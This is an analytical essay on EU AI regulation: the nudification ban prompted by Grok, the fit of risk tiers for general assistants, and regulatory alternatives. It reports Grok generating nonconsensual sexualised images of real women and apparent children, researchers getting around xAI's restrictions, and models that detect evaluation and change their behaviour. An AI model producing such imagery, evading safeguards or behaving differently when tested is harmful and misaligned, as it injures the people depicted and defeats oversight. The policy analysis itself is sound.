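"Nudification" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Euronews (2026) dates their rise to 2017 and reports more than 705 million downloads worldwide. They became an urgent political issue only after Elon Musk's company xAI added new picture-editing features to its chatbot Grok on the social network X in late December 2025. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

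The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 20,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample and did not check whether each adult image showed a real person or was made without consent, so the number of victims is unknown.

On 9 January xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy*), and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. xAI added more restrictions later that month, but the research group AI Forensics found ways around them. Regulators in the EU opened investigations under the DSA and data-protection law (Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). These laws could address how X managed the risks and handled people's data,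 but neither banned the tool. The Commission confirmed on 11 March that the AI Act did not ban it either (The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*).

The new ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. A provider breaks the law by selling or releasing a system in either of two situations:

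- The system is intended to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

Under the second situation, the ban also covers general image generators such as Grok. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make such material, so a design studio that gets a nude image by accident has not broken it.

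The ban does not cover pictures in which intimate parts stay hidden. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* describes Grok users replacing women's clothes with bikinis, so many of the images that caused the scandal would remain outside the ban. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes private users, which means a teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo does not breach the Act. The Act applies to the company that made the app, but the teenager's conduct has to be dealt with under criminal law.

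The most serious criticism is that the required safeguards are vaguely defined. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group that supported closing the gap, asked in April for a clear definition of when a general editing tool falls under the ban, and warned of side effects for open-source AI. The final recitals address some of these concerns by listing possible measures, such as refusal training and output filters, and taking into account how a system is released. But the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while a recital accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If one request in 10,000 gets past a filter, a provider cannot tell from the text whether it has broken the law and could be fined up to 7% of turnover.

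The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove its absence. Under a recital, providers of tools intended for intimate images are expected to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, but the legal article itself does not state this explicitly.

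In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) identifies national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. The AI Office, however, has sole charge of AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, and it runs until 8 January 2027. The Commission also used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. Legislators let the ban start without final guidance, although they had postponed the high-risk rules partly because guidance was missing.

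### How quickly the EU can add a ban

The EU had a ban in force a little over 11 months after the Grok scandal, while the original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Much of that speed was due to luck, because the Commission's proposal to amend the Act was already before the Parliament when the scandal broke. McNamara told Euronews (2026) that negotiators saw the proposal as an opportunity to close the gap. Agreement was also unusually broad. Eunews reports that the Parliament's committees approved their position on the amendment, including the ban, by 101 votes to 9.

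The Commission can add some uses to the high-risk list itself, but it can't change the prohibitions. It must review them every year, and if it wants a change it has to propose a new law, which the Parliament and Council must pass. This is reasonable, because a ban removes products from the market altogether and elected legislators should make that decision. But it also means that a ban tends to follow a scandal. In *Laws on AI sexual abuse images are too late for many victims*, McGill welcomes the new ban but points out that it came after predictable harm. Nudification apps had been popular for years before the EU acted, and legislators could take much longer to act on a harm they disagree about more, such as chatbots that skew voting advice.

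## Whether risk tiers fit systems with broad influence

Suppose a woman asks a general AI assistant what salary to request for a new job, and it suggests €1,000 a year less than it suggests to a man with the same CV. If her employer used AI to set her pay, that system would probably be high-risk under the Act, but the assistant is not covered by any entry on the high-risk list when it gives her this advice, even if it gives the same advice to a million other women.

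Critics who think the tiers miss such cases can put their argument in four premises:

1. The tiers assign duties by a system's intended use, which the provider fixes before sale.
2. Widely used general-purpose systems have no single use, and their effects on society come from reach and repetition.
3. Probability multiplied by severity is a poor measure of such effects.
4. The Act's additional rules, such as those on general-purpose models, do not close the gap.

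If all four premises are true, the tiers do not fit the AI systems that influence the most people. The argument combines points from several scholars, few of whom defend all of the premises.

### Whether intended use settles the duties

The first premise describes the high-risk rules fairly well, but a provider cannot avoid them just by leaving the system's purpose vague. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements show managers using the system to choose job candidates.

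DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The large model providers object that it would cover almost every general-purpose model, since any of them can rank CVs. A member of the Commission's advisory forum on the Act, writing as abeldantas in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, replies that classification under the draft depends on how a company presents and restricts its system, not only on what the system can do. Companies already train their models to refuse to explain how to make bioweapons, so they could also train them to refuse high-risk tasks. This is a good reply, but the line would be harder to draw, because an assistant that refuses to rank job applicants might also refuse to help someone choose between two babysitters.

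If the whole assistant were classified as high-risk, its provider would arguably also have to examine the salary advice, because Article 9 covers all the system's intended uses. But a provider that properly excluded the high-risk uses the Act lists would avoid the high-risk rules, and the assistant could keep giving women worse salary advice.

The Commission could respond by amending Annex III, which it must review every year. Employment is already on its list of areas, so the Commission could probably add AI that advises workers on pay. This power addresses the complaint that the list cannot keep up with technology. It addresses the first premise less well, because the same assistant also advises people on divorces, investments and which news to believe, and the Commission would be adding uses one at a time, usually after somebody had noticed a problem.

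### Whether a general assistant has no particular use

In 2023, while negotiations on the Act continued, Boine and Rolnick compared regulating general-purpose AI systems under it to fitting "a square peg into a round hole" in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*. After the Act was adopted, they returned to the subject in *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (2025). *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), examines the broader question of regulating AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications.

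A general assistant does have uses that its provider can count, but the categories in a 2025 study of ChatGPT were much broader than the entries in Annex III. OpenAI and academic economists analysed a large sample of conversations and put nearly 80% of them into three categories: practical guidance, looking for information, and writing. Practical guidance, for example, covers both a pasta recipe and advice on leaving a violent husband.

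A more important objection comes from scholars who support regulating AI by use. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that the high-risk rules should apply to concrete high-risk applications and not to the underlying model. Foreseeing every risk of every possible use would be almost impossible for a developer, and only the largest companies could afford to try. They still wanted models to be regulated, through transparency duties and rules on harmful content based on the Digital Services Act.

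Rules about uses also tend to last, because a rule on who gets a loan can apply whatever technology the lender uses. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, finds that AI supply chains are already more complex than the Act assumed, but it recommends technology-neutral changes to the framework.

These scholars are persuasive about loans and hiring, where someone makes a decision about a particular person. Their case is weaker for the second half of the premise, about reach and repetition. An assistant that gives bad salary advice can affect millions of negotiations, rather than the one a friend would affect. But search engines and television also reach millions of people, so reach and repetition may be a better argument for a law about large services than for rebuilding the AI Act.

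### Whether probability and severity capture the harm

Suppose 1.5 million women ask the assistant for salary advice in a year. Most ignore it or get the same offer they would have got without it, but one in ten ends up earning €500 a year less. The expected loss is €50 for each woman who asks, but the total is €75 million a year. Probability and severity can therefore capture small, repeated harms when multiplied by the number of people affected. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider that number when it adds uses to the list of high-risk uses.

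The calculation can still miss the effect of everyone relying on the same system. Suppose people instead consult 10,000 careers advisers with equally many clients, and each adviser is typically wrong by €1,000 in one direction or the other. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out across the labour market:

typical error of the average advice = σ ÷ √n

Here σ is one adviser's typical error and n is the number of advisers, so the average advice is wrong by about €10. If everyone uses one assistant that is just as error-prone, n is 1 and the average is wrong by about €1,000. Someone examining a single conversation would find the same probability and severity of error in both cases.

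A shared system can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this mathematically in 2021 for employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm. Each employer can make a better choice by adopting the algorithm, while the employers' hiring decisions get worse overall.

Some harms are also hard to quantify. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) argues that risk regulation works best on quantifiable problems and can make other harms invisible. She cites the US nuclear regulator's refusal to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Numbers can also hide political choices. When American regulators had to infer from animal studies how much of a carcinogen was safe for people, they settled on a factor of 100, which was partly a decision about how cautious to be. Setting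 a threshold for "fair" salary advice would involve a similar choice.

Kaminski thinks risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways, and she does not conclude that lawmakers should abandon it. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she points out that AI harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, which makes them difficult to deal with through lawsuits.

### How other laws handle diffuse harm

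Chemical, environmental and financial law all regulate harms that build up from many small contributions or spread through a whole system.

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, bases many duties on quantity. A company must register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne a year, and must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. An AI law could also add to a provider's duties as its number of users grows. But assessments under REACH mostly cover one substance at a time and can miss the effects of mixtures, much as the AI Act can miss the combined effect of many systems.

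EU law limits pollution in the air people breathe, as well as emissions from individual chimneys and cars. If a city's air contains too many fine particles, the authorities must draw up a plan to reduce them, even if every driver and factory has obeyed the law and nobody has traced a child's illness to a particular car.

Banking regulators go further in one of their main tests, which scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, regardless of how likely it is. The score depends on a bank's size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other institutions and how easily others could take over its services. Banks with high scores must hold more capital. In a passage quoted by the AI company Imbue, Kaminski has suggested that AI lawmakers look at health law and the law of financial systems.

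These laws show that the third premise is too broad as a claim about risk regulation, because regulators can handle diffuse harm by setting limits or duties for the total. However, regulators in all three fields can measure what they regulate in units such as tonnes, micrograms or euros of capital. An AI regulator could measure a salary gap in euros, but the quality of public debate has no agreed unit.

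### Whether the Act's other rules close the gap

The Act's other rules do little about the salary advice. The ban on manipulation applies only if the assistant uses manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 50 entitles the woman to know she is talking to AI, which she probably knew already. The GPAI Code lets developers of the most capable models decide whether large-scale discrimination needs a full analysis. A company could follow all these rules without comparing the advice men and women receive.

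Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, defends the legislators. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. The Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested treating it separately that November, a year before ChatGPT came out, and the French presidency developed the idea in 2022. The legislators also left the details to a code that can change without a new law. Uuk helped shape these provisions, so he has a stake in their reputation, but he accepts that only enforcement will show whether they are enough.

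His best point is that the Code can change. Systemic risk under the Act includes harm to fundamental rights, so a revised Code could call for these developers to measure differences in advice across large numbers of conversations. The fourth premise is true of the current rules, but closing much of the gap may not require new legislation. These duties would still not cover assistants built on models below the computation threshold unless the Commission designated the models individually.

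The critics' conclusion is therefore too broad. The tiers suit a tool that ranks job applicants, because its main danger comes from a known use, but they are a poor way to find harms that come from millions of people taking the same everyday advice.

### Two objections that point in opposite directions

Critics of the Act's approach to risk often object that the Act is not truly risk-based, or that risk is the wrong basis for protecting people's rights.

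Martin Ebers makes the first objection in a study promoted by CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies. He argues that the legislators fixed the risk categories in advance, with little evidence of actual harm and too little attention to benefits. A tool that finds duplicate job applications may start out as high-risk merely because recruiters use it, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. EU medical-device law, by contrast, lets a manufacturer justify a remaining risk by showing that the benefit to patients outweighs it.

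Canada's government assesses its own systems more individually. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a questionnaire, with 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, that federal projects must complete before automating a decision about people. The answers place each project on one of four levels, and the highest level requires outside peer review and yearly recertification. This is closer to what Ebers wants, but it would be harder to run for every private company in Europe. A fixed list gives a start-up a better idea of its duties before it builds anything. In its draft guidelines, the Commission also defends the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate".

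The second objection is that people should not lose their rights because a system is good for others on average. Suppose a video-interview tool treats most applicants more fairly than human recruiters do, but gives low scores to people who stammer. An assessor who looks at the average could approve it, even though people who stammer have a right not to suffer discrimination. Kaminski warns that risk analysis tends to use an average person as its standard and leave out people who differ from that standard.

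Smuha and several colleagues criticised the 2021 draft on similar grounds, arguing that it did not give fundamental rights the special status they have in law. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit describe the Act as a mixture of product safety and fundamental rights, and doubt that tools designed for product safety can properly protect those rights.

Defenders can reply that human rights law also weighs competing interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate, though not on a few, such as the ban on torture. But whoever limits a Charter right may have to justify it to a court, whereas under Article 9 of the Act, the company selling the system makes the first judgement about which risks to rights are acceptable. The objection is therefore strongest when it concerns who weighs the interests and what people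 can do if they disagree.

Ebers's objection calls for giving the benefits of AI more weight, while the rights objection calls for giving them less. In a dispute over face recognition at a railway station, Ebers's approach would lead a regulator to ask how many crimes the cameras prevent, while the rights objection would lead it to ask whether the police may scan every passenger at all. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* notes that industry has celebrated the Act's risk-based approach. This is consistent with CCIA Europe's support for Ebers, since companies can like a risk-based approach and still want it to count more of the benefits.

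### Five alternatives for one assistant

An assistant with 150 million monthly users in the EU would reach about a third of the population. This is realistic, since ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Suppose this assistant causes three problems. It tells a man to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, and he ends up in hospital. It advises women to ask for lower salaries. It also takes most of its news from three large publishers, so smaller newspapers lose readers.

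The table compares five ways of regulating the assistant, which lawmakers could combine with each other or with the tiers.

| Alternative | Overdose | Salary gap | Loss of smaller newspapers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based rules | Little help beyond existing law | Yes, if someone discovers and proves it | Probably not | Court cases, often at the victim's expense |
| Duties on the largest developers | Perhaps, through better internal checks | Only if the company has to look for it | Only if the company has to look for it | Expert supervision of whole companies |
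| DSA-style audits | Could reveal a pattern, but no compensation | Yes, if auditors test for it | Possibly, since media pluralism is a listed concern | Yearly audits and access for researchers |
| Licensing | Yes, if tests find it before release | Yes, if the licence requires a test | Unlikely, because it appears after release | Delay for each new model |
| Liability | Yes, with compensation | Mostly no | No | Insurance and litigation |

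**Rights-based rules** would let the woman challenge the salary advice regardless of the assistant's tier. EU law already bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services, and a court might apply that ban here. She would first have to discover that men get different advice, which she cannot learn from a single conversation. An equality body could run the comparison for her, but it would need money and staff. Rights would help the newspapers even less, because readers have no obvious claim to a wider choice of sources.

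Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules for the most advanced AI apply to companies, for example those that spend a billion dollars a year on AI research. Such rules could cover unreleased models as well as products, which matters after the summer's break-ins during testing. The GPAI Code already contains a small version of this idea. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, and must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it harder for everyone in a company to assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. But even an excellent risk department may never look at salary advice, and rules for the largest developers could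 miss a small firm that reaches millions of people with a free model trained by someone else.

The EU has begun to try DSA-style audits. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the DSA's duties for the largest services. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

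An auditor could find the salary gap by sending the assistant thousands of questions that differ only in the user's sex. But the designation may not cover such conversations. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request for the names of election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Il Sole 24 Ore notes that the decision refers simply to "ChatGPT", which leaves room for a broader reading.

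The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan points out that platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post, and that giving a chatbot this status would imply that somebody else had written its answers. Chatbots' content policies also fit the DSA awkwardly. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, observes that these policies are partly built into the technology rather than written down as rules. An auditor would have to test the chatbot's behaviour as well as read its written policies.

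**Licensing.** A licensing requirement would make the company prove that the assistant is safe before release. Kaminski notes that US regulators treat medicines and nuclear reactors this way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025. About three-quarters were in radiology, and none used generative AI. Licensing can therefore work for AI with a narrow purpose. The lack of generative devices may mean that the FDA's standards kept unsafe products out, or that its process is poorly suited to generative AI.

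A general assistant is hard to test in advance. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Rost adds that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model might therefore pass the licensing test and still recommend the overdose to a user who phrased the question differently. Kaminski suggests conditional licences, which would let a regulator stop uses that break the agreed conditions. These would help with problems that appear later, but the regulator would still need a way to find them.

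**Liability.** The man in hospital needs compensation, which neither the tiers nor audits give him. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or a salary lower than it should have been. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, which *Mapping generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* tested against generative AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Kaminski values liability partly because regulators can learn from each case about a danger they had missed. The salary gap and the newspapers' lost readers would lead to few such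 cases.

Audits come closest to filling the gap that the tiers leave, because they are triggered by how many people use the assistant, not by a victim's complaint. They would work better alongside liability, which at least makes companies compensate people who are injured. Both are cheaper for small firms than licensing, since only the largest services need audits and only companies whose products cause damage pay compensation. But if the Commission applies the DSA only to ChatGPT's search function, auditors may never have to examine the salary advice.
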